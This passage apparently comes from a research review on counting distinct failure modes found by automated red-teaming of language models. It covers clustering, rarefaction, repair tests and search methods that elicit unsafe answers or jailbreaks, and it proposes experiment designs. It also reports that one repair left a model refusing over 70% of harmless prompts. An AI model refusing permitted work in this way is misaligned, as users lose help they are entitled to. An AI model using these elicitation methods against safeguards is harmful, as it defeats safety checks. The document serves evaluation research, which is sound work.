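The clusters also depend on the settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations, with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster in at least one combination stayed together 55% to 82% of the time on average, depending on the model. They call this high, but the number of clusters could still change considerably. The algorithm also left 32% to 51% of failures unclustered in the five models for which they report this figure.

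### Labelling by people or models

Human raters in Huang and colleagues' study found the clusters of failures coherent and well separated. But raters see only the questions and answers, and failures with different causes can look alike, as with the calendar assistant's dates that are off by one year.

Language models can label far more cases than people can. Song and colleagues had a model label attacks using a list of 397 strategies and quote a passage from the attack to support each label. The quotes make the labels easier to check, but the count still depends on how finely the list divides strategies. The list used during training had only seven strategies, so no attacker could score more than seven.

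### Comparing equal numbers of failures

No matter how an experimenter groups failures, a larger sample will usually contain more groups. Ecologists had the same problem when comparing species counts from samples of different sizes, and developed rarefaction to deal with it. Rarefaction estimates how many groups the larger sample would have contained if it had been the same size as the smaller one.

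Suppose attacker A produces 100 failures from five failure modes, with 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 cases. Attacker B produces ten failures from four modes, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 cases. A has found more modes, but from ten times as many failures. To compare them fairly, the experimenter repeatedly draws ten of A's failures at random and averages the number of modes across the draws.

A formula gives the same average without any drawing. If a sample of N failures has Nₖ cases of mode k, the expected number of modes among n of them is

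Σₖ [1 − C(N − Nₖ, n) / C(N, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the smaller sample misses mode k altogether. This is the same reasoning as for independent restarts, except that no failure can be drawn twice. For A, the result is 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.42 + 0.27 + 0.19 = 2.6 modes. With ten failures each, B's four modes therefore beat A's 2.6.

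Song and colleagues compared attackers in this way on three commercial models. For the same number of successes, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, the strongest alternative. It also used more strategies than TROJail, another trained attacker, although the two had almost the same embedding variety on these goals (0.363 and 0.366), even after correcting for the goal. Attackers with similar embedding scores can therefore differ in how many strategies they use.

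Rarefaction could also help settle the question about ProbeLLM's clusters. An experimenter could draw 209 failures from each model, the number DeepSeek had, and rerun the clustering on each draw. If Llama still had more clusters than DeepSeek, its failures would be more varied as well as more numerous. The clustering has to be rerun because HDBSCAN depends on how densely the cases are packed.

Comparing attackers at equal numbers of failures is the right way to measure how repetitive they are, but it leaves out how many prompts they needed to find those failures. If A and B each sent 200 prompts, A found five modes and B found four with the same number of queries. A developer with a fixed budget should compare the attackers at equal numbers of target queries. This matters for attackers such as Jailbreak-R1, which rarely succeeded in Kwon and colleagues' tests but seldom repeated itself. Mistakes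 in the grouping also affect rarefaction. If the labels divide one fault into ten, rarefaction will treat them as separate modes, even at equal sample sizes.

### Testing distinctness by repair

Software testers can decide more directly whether two failures share a cause. If two inputs crash a program and one minimal patch stops both crashes, the inputs share a bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out that many inputs can trigger the same bug, and reports experiments in which the usual methods of removing duplicates grouped crashes poorly by cause. *FuzzerAid* (2022) instead used the developers' repairs to establish which crashes shared a bug.

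The equivalent test for a language model is to call two failures distinct if repairing one leaves the other in place. Van Adrichem and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since telling a model the year corrected its direct answers but rarely its choice of tense. Some such test is needed because, as the data-processing argument explains, prompts with nothing in common can lead to the same failure.

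The following procedure applies the idea to the groups that a red team has found. It is a construction, not a published method.

1. Collect enough failures in each group to train on some and keep the rest for testing.
2. For each group, repair a fresh copy of the model by training it on that group's failures. Train one more copy on ordinary data as a control.
3. Check that the repair works on the failures kept for testing. If it doesn't, the model has only memorised the examples.
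4. Test every repaired copy on every other group, and compare the results with the control.
5. Merge two groups if repairing either one also repairs the other.

Suppose a red team sorts the calendar assistant's failures by topic and gets these invented results.

| Training | Islamic dates: failure rate | Market days in Hausa: failure rate | Current year: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 80% | 75% | 60% |
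| Islamic dates | 10% | 15% | 58% |
| Market days in Hausa | 14% | 8% | 61% |
| Current year | 79% | 76% | 5% |

The first two groups of prompts look different but respond to the same repairs, so the red team would count two failure modes rather than three. Clustering by topic would keep those two groups separate.

Sometimes the repair for one group of prompts also works on a second group, but the second group's repair doesn't work on the first. Kwon and colleagues saw something similar when training on one attacker's prompts protected a model against a second attacker's, but not the reverse. The second group may be a special case of the first, or the first repair may be broader. A developer can start with the repair that covers both, but can't conclude from this result alone that the failures have one cause.

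### What the repair test costs

A full test needs at least one training run per group. Huang and colleagues found 19 clusters for Llama. Repairing each cluster three times, to allow for chance differences between training runs, and adding three controls would take 60 runs. Testing all 60 models on 20 failures from each cluster would take 22,800 queries, whereas the original search used 500 questions. The average cluster contained only about 13 failures, so the developer would also have to find more failures before starting.

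Testing a few doubtful pairs of groups takes much less work. For instance, if two groups have similar explanations but different topics, two repairs and a control may be enough to decide whether to merge them. The developer could then use the result to check the labels or clusters applied to everything else.

### Repairs that fix too much or too little

The software version of the test relies on minimal patches, and nobody knows how to make a minimal patch for a language model. Training a model to fix one failure changes many weights at once, so it may also remove a second failure with a separate cause.

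*CHASE* (2026) describes a repair with broad effects. Training a model against attacks from one automated attacker also made it more robust to other kinds of attack, but the model then refused more than 70% of the harmless prompts in some categories, including figurative language. A model that refuses almost everything will pass a test on almost any group of harmful prompts, so the repair test would merge all of those groups into one.

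*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a less extreme kind of transfer. Training a model against one problem, such as flattering its users or giving in to jailbreaks, gave it some protection against the other problems tested, depending on whether the behaviour reinforced by the training was also appropriate for them. Two failures with different causes could therefore disappear together because the same response is right for both.

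The developer can detect repairs that are too broad by testing the model on harmless prompts that closely resemble the failures. Huang and colleagues' search already collects suitable prompts, because it describes each cluster by pairing failures from the cluster's edge with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. If a repair makes the model answer these questions incorrectly, the repair is too broad.

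A repair can also be too narrow. If the developer trains the calendar assistant on Islamic dates until it memorizes them, it may still fail on market days in Hausa, even though the same bad cutting causes both failures. The held-out failures won't reveal this if they are as narrow as the training examples. The test would then count one fault as two, just as a count of different prompts does.

The result therefore depends on the method of repair. This is acceptable to a developer who wants to know how many repairs a model needs and can test with the method they will use in practice. An outside tester who can't retrain the model has fewer options. Changing the instructions may still separate some faults, but if both failures persist, the test doesn't show whether they share a cause.

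## Tests against unpenalised search on language models

Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no experiment that runs penalised threads and independent restarts on a language model with the same budget and counts the distinct failures each finds. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with investigators but report no run without the penalty. Two other red-teaming studies compare a search that encourages variety with one that doesn't. One study varies the target's answers instead of the prompts, and the other groups prompts into species.

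### Varied answers to a fixed prompt

A model that almost always refuses a request may still comply once in a few hundred attempts. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, look for these rare answers without changing the prompt. Their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), starts many answers and drops the ones that resemble each other before the target has finished writing them. To produce 16 answers of up to 512 tokens, it takes four steps:

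1. The target writes the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers.
2. The program keeps 256 of these beginnings, and the target adds 64 tokens to each.
3. The program keeps 64, and the target adds 128 tokens.
4. The program keeps 16, and the target adds the last 256 tokens.

Each selection aims for the highest value of

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs

Quality is how probable the target's text is under the target model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance is the angle between the target's internal vectors for two texts. Hajra and colleagues set λ to 64, so a 0.01 increase in average distance offsets a 0.64 drop in average quality.

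The program never checks whether an answer is unsafe. It relies on unsafe answers looking different from refusals, which make up most of the sample. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding refusals rather than from separating one kind of failure from another.

The comparison covers Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and two Llama-2 chat models, with 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. The baselines are independent sampling and diverse beam search, which builds several answers at once and penalises them for using the same tokens at the same position. An attack on a prompt succeeds if at least one answer is unsafe.

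| Share of prompts with an unsafe answer | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| PDPS | 83% | 96% |
| Independent sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |

PDPS leads by 26 to 40 percentage points. With 64 answers, it also matches the 96.5% average of 1,024 independent answers and takes 8 to 29% as long.

Diverse beam search resembles a set of penalised threads more closely than PDPS does, and on average it did worse than independent sampling. With 64 answers, it beat independent sampling on all four benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B but did worse on all four for the larger Llama. On one benchmark with the smaller Llama, only about 22 of its 64 answers contained any text. Quadrupling the penalty cut that to 12 and slightly lowered the success rate. An empty answer repeats no tokens from other answers, so it avoids the penalty without finding anything. Beam search also favours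 probable text, whereas sampling draws at random, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Equal answers, unequal computation

Comparing methods at 16 finished answers makes sense if people have to read every answer, but the methods then use different amounts of computation. If every answer runs to full length, PDPS generates 94,208 tokens to produce 16 answers, enough for 184 independent answers. To produce 64 answers, it generates 106,496 tokens, enough for 208 independent answers.

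Hajra and colleagues did not test independent sampling at those sizes. A rough logarithmic interpolation between their results for 64 and 1,024 answers gives about 80% for 184 answers and 81% for 208. On these estimates, PDPS's lead at equal computation would shrink from 38 points to about 3 in the smaller test, and from 26 to about 15 in the larger. PDPS still looks better, but mainly when it keeps more answers to the end.

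The paper gives no count of distinct unsafe answers. In its chart, PDPS found more unsafe answers per successful prompt than independent sampling for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison with diverse beam search was mixed for the Qwen models. Each average covers only the prompts on which that method succeeded, so the averages for different methods cover partly different prompts.

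Hajra and colleagues report nine measures of variety. PDPS came first on all of them on Qwen2.5-7B, but on the smaller Llama the measures sometimes conflicted. On one benchmark, the unsafe answers from PDPS had a larger average embedding distance than those from independent sampling (0.26 against 0.20), but they repeated more of each other's wording (Self-BLEU of 0.44 against 0.35). PDPS selects answers by the distance between their vectors, so a similar measure such as average embedding distance favours it.

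### Training on the failures

Hajra and colleagues also used the unsafe answers to retrain models, with refusals as the examples to imitate. They then attacked each retrained model by sampling 64 independent answers per prompt.

| Source of the unsafe answers | Attack success rate (prompts) |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Independent sampling | 36% |
| PDPS | 24% |

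This is more useful evidence than embedding distance, because a developer wants failures that lead to a better repair. However, PDPS succeeds on more prompts, so it probably supplied more training examples, and the paper doesn't compare the methods with equal numbers of examples. If the test used 100 prompts, the 12-point gap between PDPS and independent sampling is slightly under two standard errors.

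Searching the answers to a fixed prompt can only find failures that the prompt can trigger. On Qwen3-32B, with 64 answers per prompt, PDPS found an unsafe answer for 43% of prompts and independent sampling for 15%. After the researchers added a short phrase to every prompt, the rates rose to 100% and 99%. Changing the prompts made far more difference than changing how the answers were sampled, and it removed nearly all of PDPS's advantage.

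### Grouping prompts into species

Shelar and Desell search over prompts with an evolutionary method that repeatedly combines and rewrites the better ones. Llama 3.1 8B writes the prompts and answers them, and a moderation model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for one category of harm. A refusal loses 15% of its score. Every run starts with the same 50 prompts and stops after 2,000 evaluations.

The ungrouped version chooses parents from the best prompts in the whole population. The other four sort prompts into species and normally combine two from the same species. If the search stops improving, they take parents from three species, and a species that makes no progress for seven generations stops supplying parents. Grouping limits which prompts can be combined, but it doesn't lower a prompt's score for resembling another, so it lacks the kind of penalty that NCS uses.

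The four grouped versions compare prompts either by embedding distance or by whether one implies the other. They form species either around a leading prompt or by chaining together prompts that have close neighbours.

| Text comparison | Grouping | Median score of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Chains | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Chains | 0.80 | 2 |
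| Embedding distance | Leaders | 0.69 | 89 |
| Implication | Leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| None | None | 0.60 | – |

All four grouped versions have a higher median than the ungrouped search, but the ten runs of each version varied widely. Shelar and Desell estimate the advantage of chains over leaders at 0.050 with embedding distance (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with implication (−0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero. They give no interval for the difference between the grouped versions and the ungrouped search, which is the more relevant comparison here.

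The score in the second row of the table is also hard to attribute to separation. In a typical run of that version, one species held 99.5% of the grouped prompts, so the search was close to an ungrouped one, although about a third of its prompts belonged to no species. The score may be due more to the other rules for choosing parents, or to chance.

The top 50 prompts became more alike during the search in every version, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed this. Topic coverage differed more. Among results scoring at least 0.9, embedding distance with chains had 21 species covering 20 topics. Implication with chains had 70 prompts outside any species, covering only seven topics. Of those 70 prompts, 34 came from the same starting prompt.

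Part of that contrast comes from the counting method. Each species counts once, however many prompts it contains, and embedding distance tends to group prompts on the same topic into one species. The 21 species also probably came from several runs, since the median run had only three species scoring at least 0.8. Repeating the search may therefore have contributed as much to topic coverage as dividing the population did.

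The ungrouped baseline is one shared search of 2,000 evaluations, not a set of independent restarts. A researcher could use the existing records for a partial comparison by cutting off each of the ten ungrouped runs at 200 evaluations, pooling them as ten restarts, and comparing their topics with those of a single grouped run. The restarts would be at a disadvantage because each would spend 50 of its 200 evaluations on the same starting prompts.

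### Searches that share information

Outside red-teaming, a few experiments compare linked and isolated searches at equal budgets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave AI agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up a program. Some agents worked alone and others worked in teams of ten with a shared forum. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best isolated agent on ten of the 12 tasks.

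More communication did not always help. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, and on two of them it did worse than the best isolated agent. Agents on a team tend to copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying can help improve a good solution, which is what this study measured, but a red team looking for distinct failures would get the same one seven times.

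Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, tested a method in which searches communicate so that they diverge. Their model writes ten answers to a question in parallel and can fill in the tokens in any order. A token's score is lower the more of the other answers already have it in the same position. On school maths problems, the most common of the ten answers was correct more often than with independent sampling, by 2.06 percentage points in one setting and 14.5 in another, for the same number of model evaluations. This was mainly because more questions had at least one correct answer among the ten.

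They also tried a control that changed each answer's probabilities without using the other answers. At the same level of disagreement between answers, the version that used the other answers scored 2.46 points higher in the first of those settings. This is good evidence that information about the other searches can help in itself, at least in maths, where finding one correct answer is enough.

Helcig and Jaggi prove a limit as well. If each of K answers keeps its own probabilities, linking them can raise the chance that at least one is correct by no more than

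(1 − 1/K)ᴷ

which is about 35 percentage points for ten answers. The limit on spreading out software tests has the same form. A larger gain requires a penalty that changes what each thread is likely to find.

Most red-teaming studies that switch a similarity rule on and off do so within a single search. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trained an attacker with and without a diversity penalty. Its diversity score was 0.588 with the penalty and 0.514 without it, and the paper reports a trade-off between diversity and success rate. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), discarding overly similar candidates cut the number of queries by 40 to 50%, with little loss of success or of working prompts. But the paper warns that this filter narrows the search, and does not use it for the main results. Neither experiment shows whether several search threads should avoid one another.

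### Choosing a fair baseline

Unpenalised search can be hard to beat. *Fair ASR* (2026) compared red-teaming methods using the same number of target calls for each. Repeated random changes to a prompt had an average success rate of 81.3%, higher than all but one of the attacks in which a language model writes the prompts.

Independent restarts differ from independent samples because each restart uses feedback from its own earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* tested the value of this feedback by giving an attacker the same number of queries either in sequence or as independent attempts. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. When a penalised search beats independent samples, the cause may therefore be feedback rather than the penalty.

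Whether the budget is counted in proposals or tokens can also decide the result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied searches in which a language model improves computer programs. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, mainly because the model had to read earlier programs first. With equal tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less on 12 of 15 task-method combinations. Its other three leads, of 23 to 28%, were all on the same geometry problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple sampling, independent or sequential, matched or beat specialised systems in four areas. A penalised attacker that has to read what the other threads have written would use extra tokens for the same reason.

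### Three searches and a shuffled penalty

A direct test needs at least three versions of the same search. In the design proposed here, which is not a published protocol, all versions use the same attacker, target, judge and starting prompts, and each has ten threads.

1. **Independent restarts.** A thread moves to a new prompt, or a new set of instructions for its attacker, only if this improves its own success rate.
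2. **Penalised threads.** A thread also considers its distance from the nearest other thread, using the NCS acceptance rule.
3. **Shuffled control.** The program calculates the same distances but gives each thread the result that belongs to another, and reshuffles them every round.

With λ = 1, an NCS thread accepts a proposal if it would multiply the thread's shortfall from the best score by a smaller factor than it would multiply the thread's distance. Suppose the proposals in one round would double thread 1's distance, leave thread 2's unchanged and halve thread 3's. In the penalised version, thread 1 accepts its proposal if its shortfall would less than double. In the shuffled control, thread 1 might be given thread 3's factor of one half, and would then accept its proposal only if its shortfall would fall by more than half.

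The comparison of NCS with Parallel Hill-Climbing had no shuffling control, so it could not separate the effect of avoiding other threads from the effect of accepting worse results. Shuffling keeps each round's mix of strict and lenient decisions but breaks the link between those decisions and where each thread is going.

The match may weaken over time because threads in the control can crowd together, which would change the distances between them and so the factors available for shuffling. The experimenter should record how often each version accepts a worse result. If the rates diverge, the control can reuse shuffled factors recorded from a penalised run.

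A useful test would be to run the penalised version and its control twice, once using distances between prompts and once using distances between labelled failures. The data-processing argument is a reason to expect the second to find more failure modes, but labelling takes more work and introduces errors.

### Budgets, targets and repetitions

The budget should be total computation, including the judge's verdicts and any labels or vectors used in the penalty. Tokens from a large model should count for more than tokens from a small one. If a query takes 1,000 tokens in all and labelling adds 250 on a model of the same size, the penalised threads should get 8,000 queries for every 10,000 given to the independent restarts. Labelling done afterwards only to measure the results should not count.

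The penalised version also has more settings to tune. The experimenter could tune every version on a separate target with equal computation, then fix the settings for the main test. The tuning should include the number of threads, because ten may suit one version better than the other. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) studied program search using 40 runs of 200 proposals per method. With a tenth of that budget, one method did best with four long runs and another with 36 short ones.

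In the same study, the method that ranked last on one task with a single run ranked first with forty, so comparing methods at one budget is not enough. In red-teaming, an experimenter could record the failures found after computation equivalent to 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 queries. One long run supplies all four results if no setting depends on its planned length.

The tests need several target models because the advantage depends on how failures are distributed. The targets should differ in how often they fail, and preferably in who made them. Even targets from different developers would not be fully independent tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

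At least one target should be a model trained to fail in several known ways, some easy to reach and others hard, so that the experimenter can count exactly how many failure modes a search finds. The other targets should be ordinary models, because planted faults may be easier to separate than real ones. Meyer raised a similar objection to artificial errors in software testing.

The invented five-mode target gives a rough estimate of how many repetitions an experiment needs. With ten restarts, the number of modes found has a standard deviation of about 0.75. If the penalised version varies by the same amount, an experiment needs about 36 repetitions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a mode, at the usual 5% significance level. With ten repetitions of each, the smallest difference it could detect with the same probability is about 0.9 modes. Detecting a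 difference of 0.3 modes would take about 99 repetitions of each.

Evaluating independent restarts takes slightly less compute. Any ten restarts from a larger pool form a valid search, so the experimenter can use the rarefaction formula to average over all possible sets of ten. Penalised threads have to stay in their original sets because they influenced one another.

### Counting the failures

The main result should be the number of distinct failure modes found with each amount of computation. To count them, the experimenter would pool the failures from all versions and hide which version produced each one. People, or a language model that played no part in the search, would then group the failures by apparent cause. Pooling them ensures that a failure mode gets the same label whichever version found it. If it is unclear whether two groups have different causes, the repair test can help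 decide.

The grouping should not use the penalty's encoder or labels. Otherwise the penalised threads could score higher by exploiting a weakness in the measure. The risk is greater when many searches optimise a faulty score. In the token study, the highest-scoring program for scheduling 300 transactions scheduled only three. After Oved and colleagues disqualified such programs, the evolutionary method's lead over independent sampling fell from a factor of five to 2%.

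A second judge should therefore check the recorded answers from every version. It should not discard a failure just because the target answers safely when given the same prompt again, since the experiments with 1,024 answers show that some real failures are rare even for a fixed prompt. Repeating the prompt would still help estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Which results would favour each side

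| Result for distinct failure modes | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Penalised threads beat both restarts and the shuffled control | Keeping threads apart helps |
| Penalised threads and the control beat restarts by similar amounts | Accepting worse results helps, but avoiding other threads adds little |
| Penalised threads beat the control but not restarts | Separation helps, but not enough to pay for the cost of the penalty |
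| Restarts beat both | The penalty wastes computation or drives threads out of productive areas |

The first result would be the strongest evidence for using NCS in red-teaming, particularly if it held on ordinary targets as well as on the one with planted faults. The second would favour a simpler search whose threads sometimes accept worse candidates but don't communicate. If either of the last two occurred, a developer should use independent restarts.

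The penalty would look less useful if the penalised threads produced more varied prompts but no more failure modes, because rewording would explain the extra variety. Finding more failure modes with the same amount of computation would count in its favour, even if the attack success rate was lower.

Results at different budgets show how the gap between the methods changes, which the final totals do not. If penalised threads find more distinct failures at first but restarts catch up, the penalty saves computation on failures that both would find. If the gap grows, the penalised threads are probably finding failures that restarts seldom reach. An advantage that appears only at the largest budget would matter to a major developer, but not to a small team limited to 1,000 queries.

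Finding no difference would favour restarts only if the experiment were precise enough. With 36 repetitions and the same standard deviation as before, the 95% interval would extend about 0.35 of a mode on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out an average gain of half a mode. With ten repetitions, the interval would extend about 0.66 of a mode on either side, and a useful gain would still be possible.
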